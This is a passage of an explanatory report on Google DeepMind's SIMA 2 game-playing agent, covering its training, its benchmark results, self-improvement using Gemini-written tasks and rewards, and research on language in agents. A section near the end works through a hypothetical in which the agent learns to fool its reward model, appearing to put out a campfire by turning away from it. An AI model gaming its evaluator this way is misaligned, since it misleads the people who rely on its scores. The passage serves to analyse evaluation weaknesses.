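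Like the first SIMA, the agent sees only the screen and outputs several actions at a time. It also has to respond quickly, so Google DeepMind built it on Gemini Flash-Lite, which is faster but generally less capable than Gemini Pro. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), includes a measurement of how much slow responses can lower scores. On four game benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 52 points when the games paused while it computed, but only 17.6 when they kept running. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on gameplay, dropped only 4.4 points, to 29.5, and so outscored Sol when the games kept running.

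### Training the model to act

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, mostly on recordings of people playing. For many recordings, as for the first SIMA, either the player wrote the instructions afterwards or a second person wrote them during play. The developers also gave players specific tasks, such as crafting a stone axe from a saved point in a game, and had Gemini models write additional labels. They then cut most of the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each.

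Training Gemini only on gameplay could have damaged its other abilities, because the updates that improve its play also change weights it uses for conversation or arithmetic. Google DeepMind therefore mixed the gameplay with data from Gemini's pretraining. It describes this mixture as crucial for preserving those abilities, but it published no comparison with a model trained on gameplay alone.

The new agent also needed examples of reasoning and dialogue, but the recordings showed only what players did, not what they were thinking or might have told a companion. The developers chose a relatively small number of high-quality recordings and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that matched the images and actions. If a player looks around, walks to a tree and chops it down, Gemini Pro might add a thought about having spotted a tree and a message reporting that the wood is ready. Google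 DeepMind calls this **bridge data** because it connects language with action. Some examples teach the agent to correct mistakes or answer questions about the scene, and others to stay still once it has finished.

Gemini Pro had no access to the players' real reasons, so the added thoughts are plausible reconstructions. SIMA 2 learns from this data to write reasoning that fits its actions, but this does not guarantee that the reasoning improves the actions. Google DeepMind did not report how well the agent plays with its reasoning turned off.

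The last stage was RL. Each task consists of

(s₀, g, v)

where s₀ is a saved game state, g is a written instruction, and v is a verification function, a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. The agent earns reward for completing the task or, in some cases, for correctly answering a question about what it sees. Some tasks give additional reward to make the agent follow instructions more closely.

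Google DeepMind collected many of the tasks by placing people at random points in a game and asking them to suggest things to do there. It found more by running the verification functions on recordings of human play. For example, if a message about collecting raspberries appears 40 seconds into a recording, a new task can start from the state of the game shortly before that. It removed tasks that people could not finish within the time limit.

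In commercial games, the verification function usually has to rely on visible clues such as on-screen text, as in the first SIMA's tests. Instructions with no detectable result are therefore hard to use for this kind of RL, and the agent has to learn them mainly from recordings. The RL stage used only the training environments, so the games Google DeepMind had set aside for testing were still new to the agent.

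### What came with Gemini

SIMA 2 can follow descriptions that require some inference. When a user told it, "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", the agent identified a red house down the street in its internal reasoning and walked there. The first SIMA had learned its English from annotated gameplay, so it would have had trouble with a comparison that no annotator had used.

SIMA 2 also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although all its gameplay data was in English. This is particularly good evidence of what the base model contributes, because no recording paired French phrases with key presses, so the agent must have relied on Gemini's existing knowledge of French. Emojis work too, at least in simple cases. Google DeepMind found that the agent chopped down a tree when given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji.

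Users can also give instructions with pictures. In one demonstration, a user drew a tree and asked the agent to find one and do something appropriate with it. SIMA 2 found a tree in the game and began chopping it. Sketches are especially useful for showing a path or location that is awkward to describe in words.

Finally, SIMA 2 can answer a question by exploring the game to find the answer. In No Man's Sky, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. The agent walked up to one, read the text that appeared on the screen and replied that the objects seemed to be plants containing carbon. The base model would have struggled to walk over and make that text appear, although it could have read it in a screenshot. The first SIMA could walk to objects but couldn't reply.

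Google DeepMind shows SIMA 2 doing these things in selected examples but gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often the agent would succeed when a user tries something similar.

### Performance in familiar games

In more systematic tests, the agents received ordinary written instructions in games used for training. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025), SIMA 2 completed 65 per cent of the tasks, compared with 31 per cent for the first SIMA and 71 per cent for people. Each test started from a saved state that was absent from the training data.

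The success rate roughly doubled whether programs or people judged the results. This is reassuring because RL had rewarded the agent for outcomes that programs can detect. If the agent had mainly learned to trigger the detection programs, the human judges, who rated each video five times, would probably have seen a much smaller improvement.

The comparison with people is less straightforward. The players had experience with the games, but some time limits were as short as three seconds, and players lost time to inattention at the start, connection lag or fiddly controls. Google DeepMind also measured their success rate without time limits. It was higher, and it gives a better idea of what an experienced player can do. SiliconANGLE does not specify which of the two results its figure of 71 per cent refers to.

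In tasks with several steps, people received all the instructions at once, while the agent received each one only after completing the previous step. The agent therefore did not have to keep track of the whole list.

In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) of Google DeepMind describe SIMA 2's performance as "human-like play". The phrase reasonably describes its success rate on short tasks in familiar games. It would be misleading if taken to mean that SIMA 2 can play No Man's Sky for an evening as a person would, because the tests did not measure whether the agent could choose its own goals and pursue them for hours.

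SIMA 2 came closest to human performance in interaction, such as using a workbench, and in object management, such as picking up or dropping the right item. It lagged further behind in resource gathering and combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for example, usually means crouching, approaching from downwind and attacking quickly. If the deer runs away, the player has to chase it and decide what to do in a fraction of a second. People also did much better at combat when they had more time.

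The improvement over the first SIMA was especially large in commercial games, which have more menus, more varied scenery and more complicated rules than the research environments. Gemini's ability to read text on the screen probably helped with the menus. The added RL and training data may also have helped.

Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. According to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he said that earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games had not succeeded and described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

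### Performance in unfamiliar games and worlds

Google DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in environments where it had never trained to act. These environments were new in different ways:

| Environment | What was already familiar | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA | Viking survival, as in Valheim | The game's menus, graphics and rules | Success rate more than 10 percentage points above the first SIMA's |
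| Minecraft | Facts and images from Gemini's pretraining | Playing the game | Success in 26 of 50 types of task, compared with 2 for the first SIMA |
| The Gunk | Walking and using tools | A dark alien world and a suction device | Completed the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions |
| Genie 3 worlds | Everyday scenes, which Gemini had seen in photographs | Acting in photorealistic surroundings | Reached various landmarks; no success rate |

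The Minecraft tasks came from MineDojo, a collection of tests for AI agents. They involved fighting, gathering materials and making tools, and the agent attempted each type from 15 different starting conditions. SIMA 2 could, for example, collect coal and cobblestone and fight zombies and skeletons.

The result of 26 out of 50 counts the types of task in which SIMA 2 had some success, though the agent may have failed from many of the starting points. Google DeepMind suggests that the agent is approaching the level of first-time human players, who succeeded in about 19 per cent of a selection of these tasks. SIMA 2's average success rate is therefore probably much lower than 52 per cent.

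Minecraft is also an unusual choice for a test on unfamiliar games because the web is full of guides, wikis and screenshots about it. Gemini may have learned from them that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, for example. The agent still has to find the ore and use the pickaxe, so the test measures how well it turns existing knowledge into actions, which is partly why Google DeepMind chose Minecraft.

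ASKA has been available to players only since June 2024, so Gemini's pretraining probably contained far less about it than about Minecraft. That makes SIMA 2's success in ASKA harder to attribute to knowledge of the game. ASKA is therefore a better test of whether general skills carry over to a new game, whereas Minecraft tests whether Gemini's knowledge carries over into play. But ASKA resembles Valheim, one of the training games, in which players also gather wood, build and fight as Vikings.

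One ASKA task was to find a campfire, which the first SIMA struggled to do. SIMA 2 wrote that it would start by looking around, noticed something in the distance that might be a campfire, walked over to check and reported that it had found one. SIMA 2 could also navigate unfamiliar menus by reading the button labels.

### How well do people do on their first attempt?

For comparison, Google DeepMind recruited video game players who had never tried ASKA or Minecraft and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. Their success rate was about 32 per cent on 25 ASKA tasks and 19 per cent on 16 Minecraft tasks.

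These figures include only first attempts because people learned so quickly that, after two or three tasks, they knew the rules and the layout of the world and no longer counted as newcomers. The comparison is therefore between SIMA 2 and people at their weakest, and it does not show whether SIMA 2 would keep up over an hour of play as people continued to improve. AdA's developers measured such improvement directly by giving both the agent and people several attempts.

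In Minecraft, the human players and the agent also began their first attempts with different knowledge. The humans had no experience of the game, while Gemini had probably been trained on more text about Minecraft than any person could read. People who had read guides to the game but never played it would have been a closer match.

Google DeepMind warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly. A longer time limit might help people much more than an agent that keeps searching in the wrong place. Small differences between the success rates would also mean little with only 16 and 25 tasks.

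### The Gunk and the generated worlds

In The Gunk, the player cleans up a polluted planet with a handheld suction device, which SIMA 2 had never used in training. When "ABSORB" and "HOLD" appeared on the screen, the agent worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. It also climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two polluted areas. A person told it what to do throughout, so the test shows that SIMA 2 can carry out unfamiliar instructions but doesn't show that it can plan its own way through a new game. The researchers stopped the test at an early checkpoint and think the agent could probably have gone further.

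In the Genie 3 tests, SIMA 2 could reach particular objects and places in realistic city and nature scenes, which Genie 3, another AI model, generated as the agent moved through them. These scenes are very different from SIMA 2's training games, but Gemini may recognise them more easily than Minecraft's blocky animals and trees because its pretraining included many real-world images. Walking to a visible target also requires little knowledge of special rules.

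Luo and colleagues similarly argue that an agent may succeed in a held-out game because it already knows how to move around and handle objects, even if it cannot reason about unfamiliar rules. They describe a study that compared 120 combinations of data volume, variety of worlds and model size. Early in training, agents improved across many games, apparently because they were learning to use the controls. Later, they improved only on the training games and similar ones.

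This pattern would explain why SIMA 2 can walk around almost anywhere but is still unreliable at tasks specific to a new game. Gemini's knowledge can make up for some of the missing experience, as in Minecraft, and so can on-screen instructions, as in The Gunk. A game with hidden rules and no helpful text would be a harder test.

Google DeepMind regards the Genie 3 results as a first sign that agents trained in games might eventually control robots. According to SiliconANGLE, DeepMind engineer Frederic Besse said that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of the world and low-level control of its joints and wheels. The tests in virtual worlds mainly concern high-level understanding, because an agent doesn't learn to balance on two legs by pressing a key to walk forward. Togelius was open to SIMA 2's potential for robotics but noted that the real world is "both harder and easier than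 video games", according to NYU Tandon.

### What Gemini lost

Google DeepMind gave SIMA 2 three standard tests of language models to see how much game training had weakened its other abilities. The table shows how far its scores changed as a percentage of the base model's scores:

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning and RL |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench: writing programs | −4.0% | −8.4% |
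| AIME: competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond: difficult science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

For example, if the base model had scored 60 out of 100 on each test, SIMA 2 would have scored about 55 in code, 51 in mathematics and 48 in science. Google DeepMind published only the relative changes, so the actual scores may differ from these.

SIMA 2 lost almost a fifth of the base model's score in science and a substantial amount in mathematics. The report calls the losses "minor", which is fair only for code. The description makes more sense in comparison with other vision-language-action models, since training only on actions can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. SIMA 2 avoided this and kept most of the base model's performance on all three tests.

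Google DeepMind also concludes that RL caused no significant additional loss, but the results are more mixed. The loss in code doubled and the loss in science grew slightly, while the loss in mathematics shrank. Some of these changes could be due to chance, especially in mathematics, because an AIME paper has only 15 questions and a few answers can change the score substantially. The published results include no margins of error.

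None of the three tests involves a game, so they don't show how well SIMA 2 reasons while playing. They also don't cover conversation or image understanding, which matter more for a gaming companion than competition mathematics does.

### Memory and long tasks

SIMA 2 can use only a limited amount of recent history, because processing more would slow its responses. This makes long tasks difficult, since the agent may lose track of what it has already done. Google DeepMind also says the agent has trouble checking whether it has met a goal, moving precisely and understanding complicated 3D scenes.

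The developers tried to work around the short memory by letting Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2. At regular intervals, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video and writes the next instruction for SIMA 2 to carry out. It also writes a summary of what has happened so far and receives it the next time it runs, so information can remain available long after the original images have dropped out of the input.

In one demonstration, Gemini Pro and SIMA 2 used a diagram to build a campfire, which required gathering wood and stone, opening the right menu and placing the campfire while keeping track of the remaining steps. In another, a user told the agent to do the opposite of every instruction that followed. When the user then said to go right, it went left. SIMA 2 would probably forget such a rule when working alone, because it usually concentrates on its immediate instruction. Google DeepMind gives no success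 rates for the combined system, and much of the planning in these examples comes from Gemini Pro.

As of August 2026, Google DeepMind still presented SIMA 2 as its general game-playing agent. Moufarek and Bolton describe a new research project in EVE Online, a game whose universe thousands of players have shared and changed since 2003. The project's aims include memory beyond a model's context window, continual learning, and planning over weeks or months. The researchers are starting with an offline copy of the game so that their agents won't interfere with players.

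## Can SIMA 2 improve itself with tasks and rewards written by Gemini?

SIMA 2 still failed at many tasks in ASKA, a Viking game that Google DeepMind had kept out of its training. More recordings of human play would probably have helped, but people would have to make them for every new game. Google DeepMind therefore let the agent practise on its own, with one Gemini model choosing tasks and another scoring the attempts. After this practice, the agent got much further through ASKA. Its scores also rose on a fixed list of ASKA tasks and in worlds generated by Genie 3. Those scores are weaker evidence of new skill because they came from the same reward model that guided the training.

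### The loop

In SIMA 2's earlier RL, hand-written programs checked whether the agent had succeeded. A new game comes with no such programs and no list of tasks, so Gemini has to supply both. One round of practice has four steps:

1. **A task setter proposes an instruction.** This Gemini model runs alongside the game, and its prompt asks for something the agent can probably do from its current position. If the agent is standing next to a bush, the instruction might be "Gather the berries".
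2. **SIMA 2 attempts the task**, and the system records a video.
3. **A reward model scores the video.** A separate Gemini model assigns a score from 0 to 100, following a written rubric.
4. **The agent trains on the scored attempts.** The updated agent then starts the next round.

The task setter can change the task while the agent is playing. The developers can also give the task setter the agent's recent results, so that it sets more tasks of the kind the agent does badly. XLand's automatic task selection had a similar purpose, but the SIMA 2 task setter does not need the agent to try each task first. However, it may set impossible tasks in an unfamiliar game.

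The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. An agent that wanders and opens menus before picking the berries should score lower than one that goes straight to the bush. To arrive at this rubric, the developers used a small set of recordings in which people had compared pairs of attempts at the same instruction and chosen the more successful one. They adjusted the reward model's prompt until its scores agreed with those choices.

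A score of 50 or more counts as success, but comparing pairs of attempts cannot establish that threshold. If people prefer attempt A to attempt B, scores of 80 and 60 match that preference, and so do scores of 45 and 25. Yet the first pair would count as two successes and the second as two failures. Google DeepMind also collected people's yes-or-no judgements of success, which it could have used to test the threshold, but it published no such test.

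### How the agent learns from the scores

Google DeepMind says that it trains the agent on the scored attempts, but not how the scores change the agent's weights. At least two common methods would fit the description. One is to keep only the successful attempts and imitate them as if they were recordings of human play. Training would then raise

Σ log π(a | o, g), summed over attempts with R ≥ 50

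where R is the reward model's score and π(a | o, g) is the probability of the action taken, as in behavioural cloning. The other method uses every attempt and weights it by how much better or worse it was than usual:

Σ (R − b) · log π(a | o, g)

Here b is the average score on the task. If the average is 40, an attempt that scores 90 has a weight of +50, so its actions become more likely. An attempt that scores 10 has a weight of −30, so its actions become less likely.

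The first method learns nothing from failures and treats a score of 51 the same as a score of 95. The second learns from failures too, but every error in the scores affects it, not only errors that move an attempt across the threshold. Other researchers cannot reproduce the experiments or estimate their cost without knowing which method Google DeepMind used or how many attempts the agent needed.

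The report also gives no results for the improved agent in SIMA 2's original training games or on the tests of mathematics, science and code. The agent could have become better at ASKA while getting worse at something else.

Google DeepMind writes that SIMA 2 can learn new skills "from scratch in a new environment". Here, "from scratch" means that it learned without recordings of people playing ASKA, but it did not start from random weights. Its earlier training, which included the similar game Valheim, gave it some early successes to build on.

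### Practising a fixed list of tasks

The first experiment used a fixed list of ASKA tasks instead of the task setter, so that the developers could follow the agent's progress from round to round. The tasks included picking up sticks, sleeping in the shelter, extinguishing the campfire, walking to the rain collector and opening the workshop hut's menu. For comparison, people who had played ASKA for several hours also did the tasks, and the same reward model scored their attempts.

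At first, SIMA 2 scored at least 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than the human players'. It also learned to find objects it had not recognised before, such as the rain collector.

The agent was tested on the tasks it had practised, so this experiment shows improvement through practice but not transfer to other tasks. A score above 50 on every task also does not necessarily mean that the agent always succeeds. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, attempts scoring 90, 80, 20 and 20 would average 52.5, although half of them failed.

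The comparison with people favours the agent because SIMA 2 had trained to score well on this rubric, which penalises unnecessary actions, and the human players had not. Someone who looked around the camp before picking up the sticks may have completed the task but scored lower. The result therefore does not show that SIMA 2 completed more of the tasks than experienced players did.

### Letting Gemini choose the tasks

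In the second experiment, the task setter chose what SIMA 2 practised. It was prompted to focus on gathering resources, crafting, building and using menus, which help a player advance in ASKA. It also received the reward model's evaluations of the agent, so it could give more attention to weak skills. SIMA 2 initially struggled with crafting because ASKA's crafting menu is very different from those in the training games, but it learned to use the menu after focused practice.

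Google DeepMind then tested how far the agent could get through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of materials, tools and buildings that a player unlocks, with a person giving it instructions. The improved agent built a shelter within an hour, while the first SIMA and the original SIMA 2 made much less progress.

The experiment does not show how much the task setter contributed. Comparing the agent with one that practised for just as long on a fixed list of tasks, or on tasks chosen at random, would have separated the effect of choosing tasks well from the effect of extra practice in the game.

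### Practice in generated worlds

The third experiment replaced ASKA with worlds generated by Genie 3, a world model that predicts what should appear on the screen after each action. In *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer describe the aim of training agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of such worlds. A developer can get a new world by describing it, without licensing a game or building a level.

Jeff Clune, a member of the SIMA 2 team, argued in 2019 that a neural network able to simulate any kind of environment could let agents keep learning indefinitely. Google DeepMind calls its experiment the first preliminary working example of an agent learning inside such a model.

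The agent practised only in urban scenes and was tested in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding something and walking to it, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop during training or a red mushroom in the test. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

This is a better test of transfer than the fixed list in ASKA because the places and targets were new. But the tasks were mostly navigation, so the agent did not have to learn new rules or tools. A gain of 25 points also might not turn a failure into a success, since a score that rises from 10 to 35 is still below the threshold.

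### When the reward model also measures the gain

In the fixed-list and Genie 3 experiments, the reward model both guided the training and measured the result. It can mistakenly pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one. Google DeepMind did not publish how often it makes either error, so the error rates in the following examples are invented.

Random mistakes would make the improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose the reward model passes 90 per cent of successful attempts and 20 per cent of failed ones, regardless of how they failed. If p is the true success rate, the measured rate is

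0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

When true success rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the rate measured by the reward model rises only from 34 to 76 per cent, a gain of 42 percentage points instead of 60.

Mistakes that the agent can learn to cause have the opposite effect. Suppose the task is to extinguish a campfire, and the agent sometimes just turns away, so that the flames disappear from view. The reward model passes 90 per cent of the real successes, 80 per cent of these false ones and none of the obvious failures. The agent then trains by imitating the attempts that passed, and afterwards does each thing as often as it occurred among them:

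| Illustrative example | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Agent puts out the fire | 10% | 36% |
| Agent only appears to put it out | 20% | 64% |
| Agent obviously fails | 70% | 0% |
| Success rate according to the reward model | 25% | 84% |
| Attempts that the reward model judges correctly | 83% | 45% |

Out of 100 initial attempts, the reward model passes 9 real successes and 16 false ones. The agent imitates these 25 attempts, of which 36 per cent are real successes. The measured success rate rises by 59 percentage points, but the true rate rises by only 26. A second round would bring the true rate to 39 per cent, because the reward model passes real and false successes almost equally often.

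In this example, the reward model stays the same, but its accuracy falls because training produces more of the attempts that it scores incorrectly. Even if its scores agree with human preferences on early recordings, they may become unreliable after several rounds of practice.

The published results contain no evidence that SIMA 2 learned to fool its reward model in this way. Google DeepMind shows the improved agent extinguishing a campfire, so at least some of the improvement is real, but we can't tell how much from one selected example.

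Google DeepMind could have tested the improved agent independently by repeating its earlier on-screen text checks in ASKA or asking people to judge the videos, but it reports neither result. These methods also make mistakes, but the agent had not been trained on their results here.

The natural scenes in the Genie 3 experiment do not solve this problem, because the same reward model scored the agent's attempts there. If the agent had learned to walk up to any prominent object and stop, and the reward model often accepted this, the agent's scores could rise in a forest as well as in a city.

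The technology-tree test largely avoids the problem. The game determines whether the agent has collected enough materials, selected the right building and finished it, so an attempt that only looks successful does not produce a shelter. This result is good evidence that practice with Gemini's tasks and rewards taught SIMA 2 useful skills in a game it had not trained on before.

This evidence is limited. A person told the agent what to do next, so the test did not measure planning, and better instructions could have helped one agent more than another. Google DeepMind does not say how many times it ran the test or whether the instructor knew which agent was playing. The published tree also covers only the steps needed to summon the first villager, in a game about building a whole village. The test shows that the agent improved, but not how much of the rise in Gemini's scores reflected real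 improvement.

### The ideas behind the loop

Researchers had used pretrained models to provide rewards before SIMA 2. Some methods encode a written goal and an image and measure how well the two match. Google DeepMind cites *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli and colleagues, 2023) as an example. Other methods have a model compare two attempts, write a reward program or estimate how close the agent is to finishing. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour and colleagues, 2025) takes the last approach. SIMA 2's reward model takes a whole video as input, so its rewards can also reflect how the agent reached the goal.

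Two related papers, both co-authored by Clune, use models to invent tasks. OMNI (Zhang et al., 2023) uses a foundation model to propose tasks that are new, interesting and just within the agent's reach. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC (Faldor et al., 2025), adds environments written as code.

An environment written in code has an internal state, so a program can look up whether a door is open or a tower is still standing. A world generated as video offers much more variety, but a program may have only the images to inspect. Developers then rely more on a model or a person to judge whether the agent succeeded.

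### Generated worlds in 2026

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a formal description that separates these two problems. An agent needs a world that responds to its actions,

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ, e)

and a reward for its current task,

r_g(sₜ, aₜ)

The first expression gives the probabilities of the next state, given the present state s, the action a and the environment e. A world model learns to approximate these probabilities. The second expression scores the action for task g, and Zhu notes that designing it is itself an important engineering problem. By this account, a more realistic version of Genie could give SIMA 2 better practice without making its reward model more accurate.

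Google DeepMind introduced such a version in October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion among the version's features. Users can also change a world while exploring it, for example by adding characters or changing the weather. In principle, a task setter could use this to make a task gradually harder.

Google DeepMind's product page *Genie 4* mentions training agents like SIMA as a future application but reports no agent trained in the new worlds. It also describes an early robotics experiment in which a Gemini model writes a multi-step plan and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. This could produce useful simulations for robots. However, the captions describe what is supposed to happen, so a simulation that shows the plan succeeding is not evidence that a robot could carry it out.

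Several of Genie 4's current limitations matter for agent training:

- **Duration.** A session lasts around a minute, far too short for something like SIMA 2's one-hour test in ASKA.
- **Consistency.** Objects can change or disappear over time. If the agent returns to where it saw a mushroom and the mushroom has gone, it may receive a low score for doing the right thing.
- **Text.** Writing is often legible only if the user included it in the description of the world. This makes it hard to practise using menus, or to check success by reading messages on the screen.

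Agents that work in text have already benefited from generated environments. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a language model on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how computer environments respond. When an agent enters a command, for instance, the model writes the output that a real terminal would probably show. The team then trained agents with RL in these simulated environments.

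The simulator can create situations that are rare in practice. For example, it can simulate a computer with almost no free disk space, so that an installation fails halfway through, or return incomplete search results, so that the agent has to keep looking. The Qwen Team reports larger gains from simulated environments than from training in real ones alone. The team measured these gains outside the simulator, on existing benchmarks such as Tool Decathlon, whereas the Genie 3 experiment tested SIMA 2 only in other worlds made by Genie 3.

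*Qwen-AgentWorld* simulates phone and desktop screens as structured text instead of images, so its agents do not have to recognise a distant object or steer towards it with a mouse. Those two skills were most of what SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3.

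## How much does language add to a 3D game agent?

Language can help an agent in several ways. Instructions specify the goal. Words can also shape what the agent learns about its world, even if the task does not require them. And a network pretrained on text can bring in knowledge, for example, that a cushion is much the same thing as a pillow. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French because of what Gemini learned before it trained on games.

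The strongest evidence is that language helps by telling an agent its goal, since agents without instructions fail most well-designed tests. Controlled experiments also show that knowledge from text helps agents, mainly when people reword familiar tasks. Language has also sped up learning in several experiments, but some of that benefit probably doesn't depend on language specifically.

### Naming the goal

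Abi Raad and colleagues trained a version of the first SIMA that received no language during training or testing. It could still learn from the recordings what players tend to do in a given scene. This version did far worse than the full agent in the No Man's Sky comparison with human players and in all seven test environments, where each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The experiment also shows whether the test tasks require language. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can guess without instructions that it should cut the carrot. If most test scenes had been like this, the version without language would have scored well. It scored poorly, so doing something plausible was rarely enough. The SIMA team had designed some tests to guard against such guessing. Many tasks in the research environments include distractor objects, and the agent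 fails immediately if it interacts with one.

When a test lacks such safeguards, a model can succeed without instructions, as research in robotics shows. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. With instructions, the models succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of attempts. Without them, they still succeeded in 18.5, 51.7 and 69.1 per cent, because the scene often revealed the task. In the part of LIBERO where the scene stays the same and mainly the instruction varies, they succeeded in only 3 to 10 per cent of attempts without instructions.

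Fang and colleagues then gave the models new instructions for familiar scenes. The best of the three carried out the new instruction in 13.2 per cent of attempts. In 60.9 per cent, it instead carried out the task it had practised in that scene. A high score on ordinary LIBERO therefore does not show that a model follows instructions.

SIMA's ablation shows this, but it doesn't show that English is a particularly good way to name a goal. The XLand agent and AdA received their goals as coded formulas. Removing language takes away both SIMA's goal and any help language gave it in learning about its world, so the ablation measures the two effects together.

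A robot experiment in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of language from the effect of knowing which task to do. The robot succeeded in 11.3 per cent of attempts with no instruction, 37.4 per cent with an arbitrary code in place of the instruction, and 55.6 per cent with the best text encoder. The code alone gave more than half of the improvement that the text encoder gave. The researchers trained each version only once, but these differences are large.

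### Making the instruction count for more

For classifier-free guidance, which SIMA uses during play, the network scores the possible actions twice, once with the instruction and once without it. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the actions. The guided score is

z_guided = z(image, instruction) + λ · [z(image, instruction) − z(image)]

where z is an action's logit and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The difference in brackets is what the instruction changed, and the formula adds more of it.

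Suppose an agent faces an open door, with a ladder to its left, and the instruction is "climb the ladder". Players usually walk through open doors, so the agent has a habit of walking forward. With invented logits, the calculation looks like this:

| Scores used | Walk forward | Turn left | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| With the instruction, λ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
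| Guided, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Guided, λ = 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |

For λ = 1, the score for walking forward is 1 + (1 − 2) = 0, and the score for turning left is 1 + (1 − 0) = 2. *ACG* (2025), a paper on guidance for robot policies, gives an equivalent formula in terms of probabilities. In this example, the instruction multiplies the odds of turning left by about 7.4, and guidance with λ = 1 multiplies them by about 7.4 again.

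Guidance can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. If the agent has not learned the word "ladder" and its scores are the same with and without the instruction, guidance changes nothing.

Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA with and without guidance in three research environments. It did noticeably worse without guidance, but still much better than the version trained without language, so it follows instructions even without this extra step.

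In later robot experiments, reported in *CogACT2* (2026), guidance raised the success rate of a model trained on clean scenes from 70.7 to 74.0 per cent when it was tested on randomly varied ones. It made almost no difference in clean scenes. When the second calculation left out the image as well as the instruction, success in the varied scenes was only 70.9 per cent, so the gain came specifically from emphasising language.

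Fang and colleagues used a similar method on their new instructions for familiar scenes. The best model touched the right object in 40.5 per cent of attempts, up from 30.8, but its success rate rose only from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent, since a robot that reaches for the right object can still fail to move it correctly. In *SENTINEL* (2025), stronger guidance made a humanoid robot's movements match the commands better but lowered its success rate, perhaps because its control became less stable.

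### How an agent learns its first words

An agent that starts from random weights has to learn what an instruction means while it learns to see and move. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, placed such an agent in a room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction, such as "striped" or "larger". It received a reward of 1 for choosing the right object and −1 for the wrong one.

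With RL alone, the agent learned nothing even after millions of episodes. It received a reward only when it chose an object, so it made no use of most of what it saw. The agent could learn from a vocabulary of 59 words once it was also trained to make predictions, including what it would see after its next action and which instruction words matched the current image.

The trained agent could follow new combinations of words it had learned. For example, it could find a red ladder after learning "red" and "ladder" separately. It also applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but was less reliable with "lighter" and "darker" on new colours.

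An agent that already knew 20 shape words learned another 20 faster than an agent that knew only two. Both learned faster than a new agent, which spent much of its early training on basic vision and movement.

### Learning from explanations

Predicting words can also help with a task that needs no language. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for picking the odd one out of four objects, such as the only green one. In a 3D room, agents trained without explanations stayed near chance. Other agents also learned to predict explanations, which were short sentences about the objects' relevant features and why a choice was right or wrong. These agents succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time and needed no explanations during the test.

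Explanations also influenced what the agents learned from ambiguous examples. In one experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could identify it by any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Agents whose training explanations mentioned only shape chose by shape more than 85 per cent of the time, although the rewards had been the same.

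The sentences helped only when the agents had to predict them. Agents did not benefit from receiving the sentences as an extra input or from predicting irrelevant sentences. The agents knew no English beforehand, so the sentences worked as informative training labels rather than as advice they already understood. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predictions in another form could probably help in the same way if they drew attention to the same features.

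### Exploring with the help of descriptions

Some RL agents receive a bonus for finding something new, which encourages them to explore when ordinary rewards are rare. But in a 3D world, every new angle on the same sofa produces a different image. The caption "a sofa" stays the same, so an agent that measures novelty by captions earns more of the bonus by looking elsewhere.

Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, tested this in a simulated house and a simulated city. They used the captions only to calculate the exploration bonus, not as input to the policy. In the city, agents with this bonus covered up to three times as much ground as agents with a purely visual one. Using an image encoder pretrained on captioned pictures doubled the area covered, without any captions from the environment. In the house, language-based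 bonuses made learning 18 to 70 per cent more efficient, depending on the task and the pretrained model.

Captions sort many images into a few groups, and Tam and colleagues found that these groups had to match meaningful differences in the world for agents to learn harder tasks. When captions were assigned to images arbitrarily, with each caption kept about equally common, agents could still learn to lift objects but failed at the harder tasks of putting an object somewhere or finding one.

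Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, studied 13 two-dimensional tasks, many of them from a game in which messages such as "You kill the minotaur!" appear on the screen. One of their methods, L-NovelD, adds a bonus of

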